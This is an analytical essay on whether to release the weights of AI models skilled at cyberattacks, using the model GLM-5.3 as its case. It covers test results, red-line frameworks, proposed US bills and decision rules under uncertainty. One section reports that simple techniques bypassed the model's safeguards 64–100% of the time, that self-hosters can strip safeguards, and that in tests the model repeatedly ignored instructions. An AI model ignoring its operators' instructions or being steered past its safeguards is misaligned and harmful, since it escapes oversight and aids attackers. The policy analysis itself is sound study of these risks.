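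*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Temporary guardrails give defenders a head start but don't prevent misuse after the weights are released. Releasing the weights also made it pointless for Z.ai to reserve the sensitive functions for verified users.

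### What the testers found

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. The model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article about the dispute. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

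GLM-5.3's weak safeguards probably matter less than its hacking skill, because people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made this point about the earlier GLM-5.2. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would mainly have slowed unskilled users and people who rent the model from a hosting company.

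Other testers also found the model unusually capable. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

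Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models than Anthropic's figures do. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Kimi K3, the best open model a month earlier, had scored 32% when NIST tested it. The comparison is rough because different testers produced these scores. Still, K3 doesn't look like a close substitute for GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so Z.ai could hardly have argued that releasing GLM-5.3 added no risk.

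Anthropic and Z.ai both had an interest in how people judged GLM-5.3. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with it, and filed to go public a month after its report. Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for nearing the best US models, so Z.ai had reason to advertise a powerful successor and get people using it. But the two rivals and the two government institutes broadly agree about the model's abilities, so the evidence on that point is fairly strong, though they disagree about whether Z.ai should have published the model.

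### What six quiet weeks can show

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, replied to the warnings on 6 October in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". More than a month after the weights came out, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Blanco makes the stronger claim that nobody has publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but that this would have been "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk".

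Lambert was responding to claims like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals. Lambert thought warnings like this were predictions that events could prove wrong, and six quiet weeks are evidence against the idea that such a model would cause chaos at once.

They count for much less against a steady rise in serious attacks. The table shows how likely six weeks with no known attacks would be at different rates of attack, assuming attacks come at random. The last column assumes that investigators trace only one attack in five to the model, which is an invented figure.

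| Serious attacks that the model makes possible | Chance of silence if investigators trace every attack | Chance of silence if they trace one in five |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.2% | 30% |
| One a month | 25% | 76% |
| One a year | 89% | 98% |

Even if GLM-5.3 enabled one serious attack every month, the public would probably still have heard nothing by 6 October. Criminals also need time to build tools around a new model, and Halstead and Righetti expected the danger to keep rising for up to three months after a release. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. Their warning is a little too strong, but a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about rare events, as with laboratory accidents.

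October was much less quiet. Researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including some in the software-development platform GitLab, that people began calling it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his post but wrote that he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change that AI was forcing on the whole software industry. Mowshowitz (2026), who is generally more worried about AI, wrote in his newsletter *AI #192* on 29 October that there had been no major damage yet because well-meaning testers had carried out most of the important hacks. He thought this luck would not last.

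It is hard to tell how much GLM-5.3 contributed to any of this. Closed models were finding flaws too, and a rise in disclosures partly reflects defenders searching harder. Investigators can sometimes identify the model, as with the attacks on South Korean banks that used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. That case also suggests that attackers don't need the strongest open model. Lambert gives an example of what skilled users can do with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used it to create a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, which is one reason an exploit found in a test doesn't lead directly to harm.

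### The framework that Z.ai helped to write

In November, Tse and colleagues published a framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai that covers only open models near the frontier. It takes its red lines from a companion document that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory issued in July. In both documents, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks, biological threats or mass manipulation, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Developers use these lines to put each model into a zone.

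| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take precautions | Use staged, vetted or hosted access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

To place a model, developers consider four dimensions of risk:

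- deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what rules and oversight
- threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools to groups with as much money and skill as the developer
- enabling capability, meaning the most dangerous things a well-resourced group could get the model to do
- societal resilience, meaning how well people can withstand attacks and recover from them

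The environment, the threats and the capability together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses a threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Developers are supposed to judge this as a whole rather than set a pass mark for each dimension.

An open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because nobody can supervise its use and a single release reaches every kind of attacker at once. Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower.

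Tse and colleagues advise developers to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit when choosing how to release a model. They expect developers with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model. This is the right comparison for a net assessment, but they don't explain how to measure the benefit or what to do when two developers disagree. In practice, benefits matter mainly in the yellow zone, because a green model can be released even if it benefits nobody, and a large benefit is not enough to permit release of a red one.

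The prohibition is also less strict than the word "red" suggests, because the level of danger at which a model turns red rises as society's defences improve. Tse and colleagues think open weights can strengthen those defences, so help for defenders can affect whether a model crosses the line, while other benefits, such as cheaper customer service, can't. It makes sense to consider resilience, since the harm from an exploit depends on how quickly people install fixes. But this leaves the developer with the kind of difficult judgement that a red line is supposed to remove. The developer also does the re-evaluation that can end a suspension.

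Tse and colleagues want the most thorough testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for models well below them. If closed models keep improving, a model with GLM-5.3's abilities will eventually qualify for light checks, even though it will be as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3 is now. To guard against this, they tell developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases in risk should change the threshold for release.

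The framework's treatment of GLM-5.3 reflects Z.ai's role as an author. Tse and colleagues present the model as a good example of staged release without placing it in any zone. They write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they cite Z.ai's own announcement of 14 August, eleven days before the weights came out. The framework came too late to constrain that release, so its real test will be the next model that Z.ai wants to publish.

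### Why set the limit in advance

A red line makes it harder for a developer to talk itself into a release. In the running example, open weights add 20 units of benefit and 25 of harm, so the developer should keep the model hosted. If it overestimates the benefit by 30%, it will count 26 units and release the weights. An honest but enthusiastic developer can make this mistake because nobody can measure either quantity well. Test results leave less room for this kind of error but don't eliminate it. Noze notes that for one hacking test, Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's speed, which is defensible but could affect the ranking.

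The problem gets worse when several companies have similar models. Imagine that five developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 67%:

**1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67**

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If even one of the five developers mistakenly releases its weights, the other four can't recall them. Özcan and colleagues described the same situation in practice, with one company free to publish what another considers too dangerous. A shared red line would help only if all five developers accepted it.

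A limit is easier to agree on before a model is built, because by the time the model is ready, its developer has spent a great deal of money and customers are waiting. Setting it early also changes what developers build. A company that knows it can't publish a model above a certain level of hacking skill might leave out the kind of practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. A limit also suits a decision that can't be undone, such as releasing weights, because wrongly withholding them is easier to correct.

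All of this depends on somebody checking compliance. Özcan and colleagues point out that when Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one, and without it outsiders could not tell whether Meta had respected its limits.

### What a fixed line leaves out

A fixed limit applies equally to a model that would help thousands of hospitals and one that would help nobody. It also applies regardless of whether similar models are already available. Once GLM-5.3 was public, a rule against publishing any model with its hacking skills would have prevented little additional harm, since criminals could already download GLM-5.3. The rule would still have stopped an American company from publishing an equivalent for customers who can't use Chinese software.

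The limit may also be in the wrong place. Anterola and colleagues want stronger safeguards once a model can complete a whole simulated attack on a company network. But they roughly estimate that a model that never completed one would still do nearly three-quarters as much harm as a model like Mythos Preview. If that is anywhere near right, most of the harm comes from models that such a limit would allow. The limit is aimed at rare, severe attacks, so models below it aren't necessarily safe.

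Test scores are too noisy to support a sharp boundary. A rule against publishing any model that built at least 56 exploits in 410 attempts would have allowed GLM-5.3, which built 50. But Mythos Preview, which built 56, would fall below that limit by chance in nearly half of repeat tests. Regulators can reduce this problem by running more attempts or by setting the limit well below the level they fear. Tse and colleagues want an extra margin for open weights for the second purpose, but a wide margin also forbids more models that would have done no harm.

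A Lawfare column makes the more basic objection that everyone will eventually have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer. It calls the effort to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Better security is worth having under any rule, but a limit that only delays a model can still prevent harm if defenders use the time. Eleven days was too short for most of them.

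### A line first, then balancing

Many people who favour red lines would still weigh benefits and harms for models below the line. The table compares this combined rule with a red line alone and weighing alone for four invented models.

| Model | Above the line? | Estimated net value | Line only | Balancing only | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | +4 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
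| B | No | −4 | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| C | Yes | +4 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| D | Yes | −4 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

The mixed rule is stricter than either of its parts, because it withholds every model that either part would withhold. It withholds model B, which falls below the fixed limit but does more harm than good. OpenAI's framework doesn't address that case, because it doesn't weigh benefits. The drawback of the mixed rule is that it also withholds model C, which exceeds the limit but looks worth releasing.

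Whether that price is worth paying depends on how far people can trust the estimate of +4, and on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong estimate means a loss of 4, publishing models like C pays off as long as the estimate is right more than half the time. If it means a loss of 40, the estimate has to be right at least 91% of the time:

**0.91 × 4 ≈ 0.09 × 40**

This suggests setting fixed limits where mistakes would be very harmful compared with the possible benefit, and weighing ordinary fraud and nuisance case by case. Help with a pandemic virus clearly belongs under a fixed limit. GLM-5.3 is a harder case, because a serious cyberattack can do billions of dollars of damage, but people can usually repair it, and the skills used in an attack also help people find flaws in their own software.

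### "Intolerable" risks and rivals' releases

AI companies have already promised to set limits of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu AI (Z.ai's name in China), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

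This commitment is formally a red line, so a company can't excuse an intolerable risk by pointing to benefits. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Much also depends on what counts as adequate mitigation. Monitoring and refusals may be enough for a hosted model but not for published weights, so a company that took its promise seriously would publish only models whose risk is tolerable without those safeguards.

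Some companies have also reserved the right to relax their limits if a competitor crosses them first. OpenAI's policy allows weaker safeguards after a rival's dangerous release, and the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024 has a similar clause. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

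These clauses replace a fixed limit with a comparison of marginal risk just when the limit starts to put the company at a disadvantage. The argument for them is reasonable, because holding back a model that adds no harm helps nobody. But they count an existing substitute as lowering the added risk of a release without also counting it as lowering the added benefit, and they can let companies take turns raising the level of danger. A safer clause would allow a developer to match, but not exceed, what the rival's model can already do in the same area and in the same form of release. Under such a clause, GLM-5.3 could justify the release of another open model that is equally good at hacking, but not one as good as Mythos 5.

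Tse and colleagues would let a threshold rise as society becomes more resilient, for example when companies patch software faster or DNA suppliers screen their orders. This is a better reason to raise it than a rival's release, because stronger defences reduce the danger, whereas the release shows only that the danger is already present.

### How the bills in Congress would decide

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate the most advanced models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, each would set up a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much they fix in advance.

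Under the licensing system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, officials would have to decide each case. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, leaving the regulator to decide what is too dangerous without a statutory threshold. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. That limit would apply to the whole series of models rather than to each model separately, so it could restrict small advances that each look harmless.

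A power to block "dangerous" models leaves unclear whether officials should also consider benefits. GLM-5.3 is both dangerous and useful. An official who looked only at danger would block an American equivalent without considering how it would help defenders, or how much harm it would add now that GLM-5.3 is public. Congress could avoid this by banning the publication of models with any of a few named abilities and requiring the regulator to compare added benefit with added harm for all other models.

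The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability makes developers weigh some of the risks and benefits themselves. But a criminal who uses downloaded weights to break into a bank intends the result, so this part of the draft may not cover deliberate misuse, the main worry about open models.

None of the three could have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China. Timing would also be a problem in regulating American models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months.

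## A model of four release policies and the choice of decision rule

Holding back a model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for eleven days, protects people only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Commey used this idea in a mathematical model to compare four release policies by the harm and benefit each would bring over time. The inputs are illustrative, so the results are not suitable for choosing a policy for a real AI model. But the calculation puts benefit and harm on one scale, which OpenAI, Meta and Google did not do, and it shows which unknown facts could change the answer.

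### Four policies and three groups

Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model and decides who can use it. Under a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, and then publishes the weights. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards, such as trained refusals, or with almost none.

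Commey considers three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model. They may steal weights, train a model on another model's outputs or download a foreign model. Defenders, such as software maintainers and small companies, also look for a substitute but often lack those options. Casual attackers make little effort, so they misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get.

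### How much release adds for each group

Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a steady yearly rate, λ, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Publishing the weights helps a group only while it has no substitute. If the model is worth q units of capability to that group, release therefore adds, on average:

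**Capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)**

Commey sets q at 0.95 for defenders and 1.10 for skilled attackers, who get more out of the model. After one year, this gives:

**Defenders: 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47**

**Skilled attackers: 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43**

Defenders gain slightly more from release, because by then skilled attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50% for defenders. For about the first seven months, however, skilled attackers gain more. Two reviewers with the same inputs could therefore disagree because one looks half a year ahead and the other two years.

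The effect of release also depends on who finds substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find them quickly (λ = 1.5), attackers find them slowly (λ = 0.2), and the model is equally useful to both. Release adds 0.82 for the attackers and only 0.22 for the defenders. Much of the case for withholding rests on casual attackers, who hardly ever find a substitute and so gain nearly the full value of the model whenever it is released.

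Commey treats the two searches as independent, which is doubtful. Often the most likely substitute is another developer's open model, which everyone can download on the same day. Attackers and defenders then differ mainly in how quickly they can put it to use. When Commey added these delays to the policy model, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only if defenders were quicker than skilled attackers.

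### Whether a head start works

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if the selected defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

**μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here λ is the skilled attackers' rate. The fraction is the chance that defenders win a race with no deadline, and the part in brackets accounts for the deadline. Commey's baseline value for μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. The last column shows the result if they take two years instead.

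| Length of window | Defenders take five months | Defenders take two years |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 1% |
| 5 months | 55% | 16% |
| 1.72 years, the best length at the baseline | 72% | 32% |
| No deadline | 72% | 34% |

A longer window can't raise the chance above 72% at the baseline, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. The slower column may be more realistic for software that volunteers maintain, given their backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic. Commey recommends tying the end of the window to results, such as tested patches, rather than to a date. Even then, attackers would keep searching while the developer waited for the slowest maintainers.

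### How the four policies rank

Commey compares the policies by adding up each year's benefits, subtracting the harm, and giving later years less weight. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. The harm from skilled attackers rises at an increasing rate as the gap between their abilities and the defenders' widens. Casual misuse adds a separate harm each year. Policies that publish the weights also carry a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights after release. The totals in the table are the ones Commey reports, and the other columns are calculated from the paper's formulas and baseline inputs.

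| Policy | Benefits | Harm | Penalty for irreversibility | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | 0 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Open weights with few safeguards | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.955 |

The units have no meaning outside the model. Every total is negative, partly because it includes harm that attackers would do even without AI, so only the differences between policies matter. The window policy ranks first by a small margin. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and found that 1.72 years was best, but warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

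At the model's baseline, controlled access and safeguarded open weights lead to almost the same harm, because defenders fall behind skilled attackers more often under controlled access, while casual attackers do more damage under open weights. Open weights rank higher because Commey assumes that they bring 0.74 more in benefits, which outweighs the penalty of 0.38. Nobody has measured these benefits, and the two policies would tie if the extra benefit were only slightly more than half as large.

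The ranking also depends on how well removable safeguards work. Commey assumes they deter 62% of casual misuse, although skilled users can strip them out. If they deterred less than about 42%, controlled access would rank above immediate release with safeguards. The true figure could well be low, since casual attackers can download versions that others have already stripped of safeguards.

Commey then repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate competing effects and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider, almost level with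 safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. In the main set of combinations, the share for controlled access rose from 2.5% where casual misuse was lightest to 38.2% where it was heaviest.

The penalty for irreversibility also has a limited range. For safeguarded open weights, it never exceeds 0.65 in the main set, but at the baseline, controlled access would rank ahead of them with a penalty of about 0.73. A low limit may be reasonable for cybercrime, which people can usually recover from. If published weights could help somebody start a pandemic, the penalty could be many times larger, and controlled access would rank far ahead.

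### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute. A developer without these measurements faces deep uncertainty, which means that the people involved can't agree on the probabilities or on how the consequences would arise. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses the related case in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

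In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the one step in such choices that almost everyone accepts, which is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. Economists have several reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Ferguson's remark that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

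Suppose a developer is choosing among three release policies and doesn't know whether the world is benign or hostile. In the benign world people mostly use the model well, and in the hostile one attackers gain far more from it than defenders. The payoffs below are invented net values in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Benign world | Hostile world | Average if 80% likely to be benign | Worst result | Largest regret |
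|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 10 | −12 | 5.6 | −12 | 11 |
| Defender-first window | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 5 |
| Hosted access | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −1 | 9 |

None of the three policies is worse than another in both worlds, so the first step eliminates none of them. A different policy is best in each of the last three columns.

**Expected value.** This rule chooses open weights, which have the highest average. Its weakness is that the choice depends on the 80% probability assigned to the benign world. An expert who thought that world only 40% likely would choose hosted access by the same rule. People who know nothing about the possibilities sometimes treat them all as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary. In this example, doing so produces a tie between hosted access and the window. If somebody then splits the hostile world into one with cyberattacks and one with bioweapons,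 the benign world's probability falls to a third and hosted access has the highest average.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose a policy. Open weights have the highest average outcome whenever the chance of a benign world is above about 58%, so experts whose estimates run from 60% to 95% can still agree on that policy. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when the uncertainty has known limits.

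The maximin rule, which Selgelid thought too cautious, selects the policy with the best worst case. Here that is hosted access, which can lose at most 1. The rule would select hosted access even if the chance of a hostile world were one in a million.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only when the person choosing can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and faces hardly acceptable outcomes if the gamble goes wrong. Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. He adds that the bad outcome has to be realistic, since people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost anything.

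Rawls's conditions fit some releases much better than others. If a good open model already exists, a second may add very little benefit, so a developer gives up little by withholding one that might help somebody make a pandemic virus. The conditions fit poorly when a release would give millions of people something they can't get elsewhere. Sunstein (2019) says in *Maximin* that the rule is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation, though he accepts it under certain conditions. The rule also can't help a developer choose if every option could end in disaster. In Greenblatt's view, withholding weights might raise the chance of an AI takeover, so either publishing or withholding could lead to the worst outcome.

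### The smallest regret

Regret is the difference between the payoff of a choice and the payoff of the best choice in the same world. In the benign world, hosted access yields 1 and open weights yield 10, so hosted access has a regret of 9. In the hostile world, open weights lose 12 and hosted access loses 1, so open weights have a regret of 11. The window has a regret of 5 in one world and 4 in the other. A developer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose the window.

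This rule gives missed benefits the same weight as harm, which suits a net assessment, but a regret of 5 is harder to interpret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) offers one interpretation, in which the largest regret is the most a policymaker might have to pay if required to compensate everyone for the effects of a wrong decision.

The rule's choice can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose the developer could also publish the weights together with automated hacking tools, with results of 20 in the benign world and −40 in the hostile one. This option's largest regret is 39, so the rule rejects it. But the best result in the benign world is now 20, which raises the largest regret to 15 for the window and 19 for hosted access. For open weights it stays at 11, so the rule now favours open weights. A developer could therefore use the rule to justify an open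 release by adding a reckless option to the list.

### Good enough in as many cases as possible

Under robust satisficing, the developer sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the policy that reaches it under the widest range of assumptions, rather than the policy with the highest average or the smallest loss. The table shows how likely the benign world has to be for each policy's average result to reach each of three possible minimums.

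| Minimum average result | Open weights | Defender-first window | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 45% | 30% | Any probability |
| 0.5 | 57% | 55% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 70% | Never |

A developer who can tolerate a loss of 2 should choose hosted access, because it is acceptable at any probability. One who needs at least 0.5 should choose the window, and one who needs at least 2 should choose open weights. This method replaces the argument about the exact probability with one about the minimum acceptable outcome, which determines the choice. A company with investors to satisfy may set a much higher minimum than the public would.

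Robust satisficing suits problems like Commey's, in which an analyst can test a policy against thousands of combinations of inputs. But Commey counted how often each policy came first, and a policy that often comes first can still do terribly in the remaining cases. To apply robust satisficing, someone would have to count how often each policy stayed above an agreed minimum.

### The value of waiting

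The rules so far treat the choice as final, but a developer can host a model now and publish the weights later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar problem in land use. An owner who preserves land this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. If the owner will learn more in the meantime, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of averages leaves out. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that the irreversible step must therefore pass a stricter test. Developing now has to be better than waiting and then choosing, as well as better than preserving the land for good.

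In the running example, suppose a period of hosted access would reveal whether the world is benign or hostile. The developer would then publish the weights in the benign world and keep the model hosted in the hostile one.

**Choosing after learning: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8**

**Choosing now: 5.6**

The information is worth 2.2. If the delay reduces the benefit by 2 units in the benign world, or 1.6 on average, the developer is still better off by 0.6 if it waits. This calculation uses ordinary averages, so the result doesn't depend on any special aversion to losses.

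Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision has this value only because people learn while they wait. That is a serious limitation for model weights, because hosted access may reveal little about what people would do once they could alter the model. If the hosted period detected only half of hostile worlds, waiting would bring 5.1 on average, less than immediate release. With these payoffs, waiting is worthwhile only if the developer detects at least 73% of hostile worlds without any false alarms.

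Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about global warming, where a government that delays avoids wasting money but lets the damage build up. Similarly, a hospital that loses its records to an attack this year won't get them back when the developer releases a useful defensive model next year. Sunstein adds that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes it hard to calculate what will be lost by waiting.

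Economists have rarely measured the value of waiting. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which this value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. Similarly, the assumed benefits changed Commey's ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers found substitutes.

### Precaution and its critics

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Mild versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the strongest versions put the burden of proof on people who create a possible risk, and require governments to regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Hassett's demand that AI models be "proven safe" is a strong version. Özcan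 and colleagues propose a milder, tiered system in which developers can open a model further as they demonstrate its safety in a particular context.

Critics usually object that precaution sacrifices too much. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the precautionary principle to AI in international law, notes the complaint that a proposed California law would inevitably discourage innovation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) acknowledges the same criticism but argues that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes support precaution in complex systems, where early intervention may be the only kind that works.

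The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes a deeper objection, that the strong version of the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Publishing a model's weights might help attackers, and withholding them might leave a hospital unable to investigate an attack. If a developer has to prove that its choice is safe, it can neither publish nor withhold. People who use the principle usually avoid this problem by treating one option as the safe one, often without explaining why.

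A narrower version can escape the paralysis by stating how large the unknown danger would have to be. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds an extra possibility for outcomes that nobody has thought of, gives it a weight, and sets limits on how much better the safe option could be if it occurred. In the example, open weights beat hosted access by 5 units on average in the two worlds the developer has listed. If those worlds count for 90% and unforeseen outcomes for 10%, hosted access has to be at least 45 units better in the unforeseen cases to justify precaution:

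**0.1 × 45 = 0.9 × 5**

The developer would still have to guess both the weight and the 45. But other people could at least ask whether a surprise that bad is plausible for a small translation model or for one that can design viruses.

### When several developers can publish

Because of the unilateralist's curse, even a careful rule can fail if many developers apply it separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even when everyone wants the common good, if each person's estimate of the value of acting has a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors are typically about 1, a single person wrongly acts 16% of the time, but among four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 released rabbits that became a national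 pest in Australia, although many others could have released rabbits there earlier.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or take a vote. For the five developers in the earlier example, a binding majority vote would cut the chance of a harmful release from 67% to about 6%. In 1974 biologists similarly paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety rules.

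The curse also applies in reverse when any one developer can block a good release. If a beneficial release needed the approval of all five developers, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, it would go ahead only 33% of the time. A majority vote avoids most wrongful releases and most wrongful refusals, but Z.ai and Anthropic have no shared body that could hold one. A developer that expected to lose the vote could also publish its weights anyway.

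*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the result assumes people naively follow their own judgement. A sensible developer would notice that its decision matters only if nobody else has published, and would ask why the others held back. Suppose a benign world and a hostile one seem equally likely at first, and each of five developers has a 75% chance of judging correctly which one it is in. If one favours release and the other four have independently judged the world hostile, the chance that it is benign is only 1 in 28. According to the forum post, however, even rational developers would make many mistakes, and a majority vote would reduce them much faster.

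Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted alone have done more good than harm, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most other officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. But his example is a weak argument for publishing dangerous weights, because the worst possible outcome of his leak was much more limited than that of releasing such weights.

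Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions already control the curse in many fields. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate on to trials, because the trials will catch most dangerous ones. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three descriptions. A developer that hosts its model is closer to the chemist's position than one that releases the weights, because it can still withdraw the model.

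In practice, developers also have commercial motives and read many of the same test results, so their errors aren't independent. Five companies that trust the same flawed test have little more protection than one. A competitor may also withhold weights for commercial reasons. Anthropic earns money from hosted access, so its decision to keep weights private is weaker evidence that a release would be harmful than the same decision by a developer that gains nothing from it.
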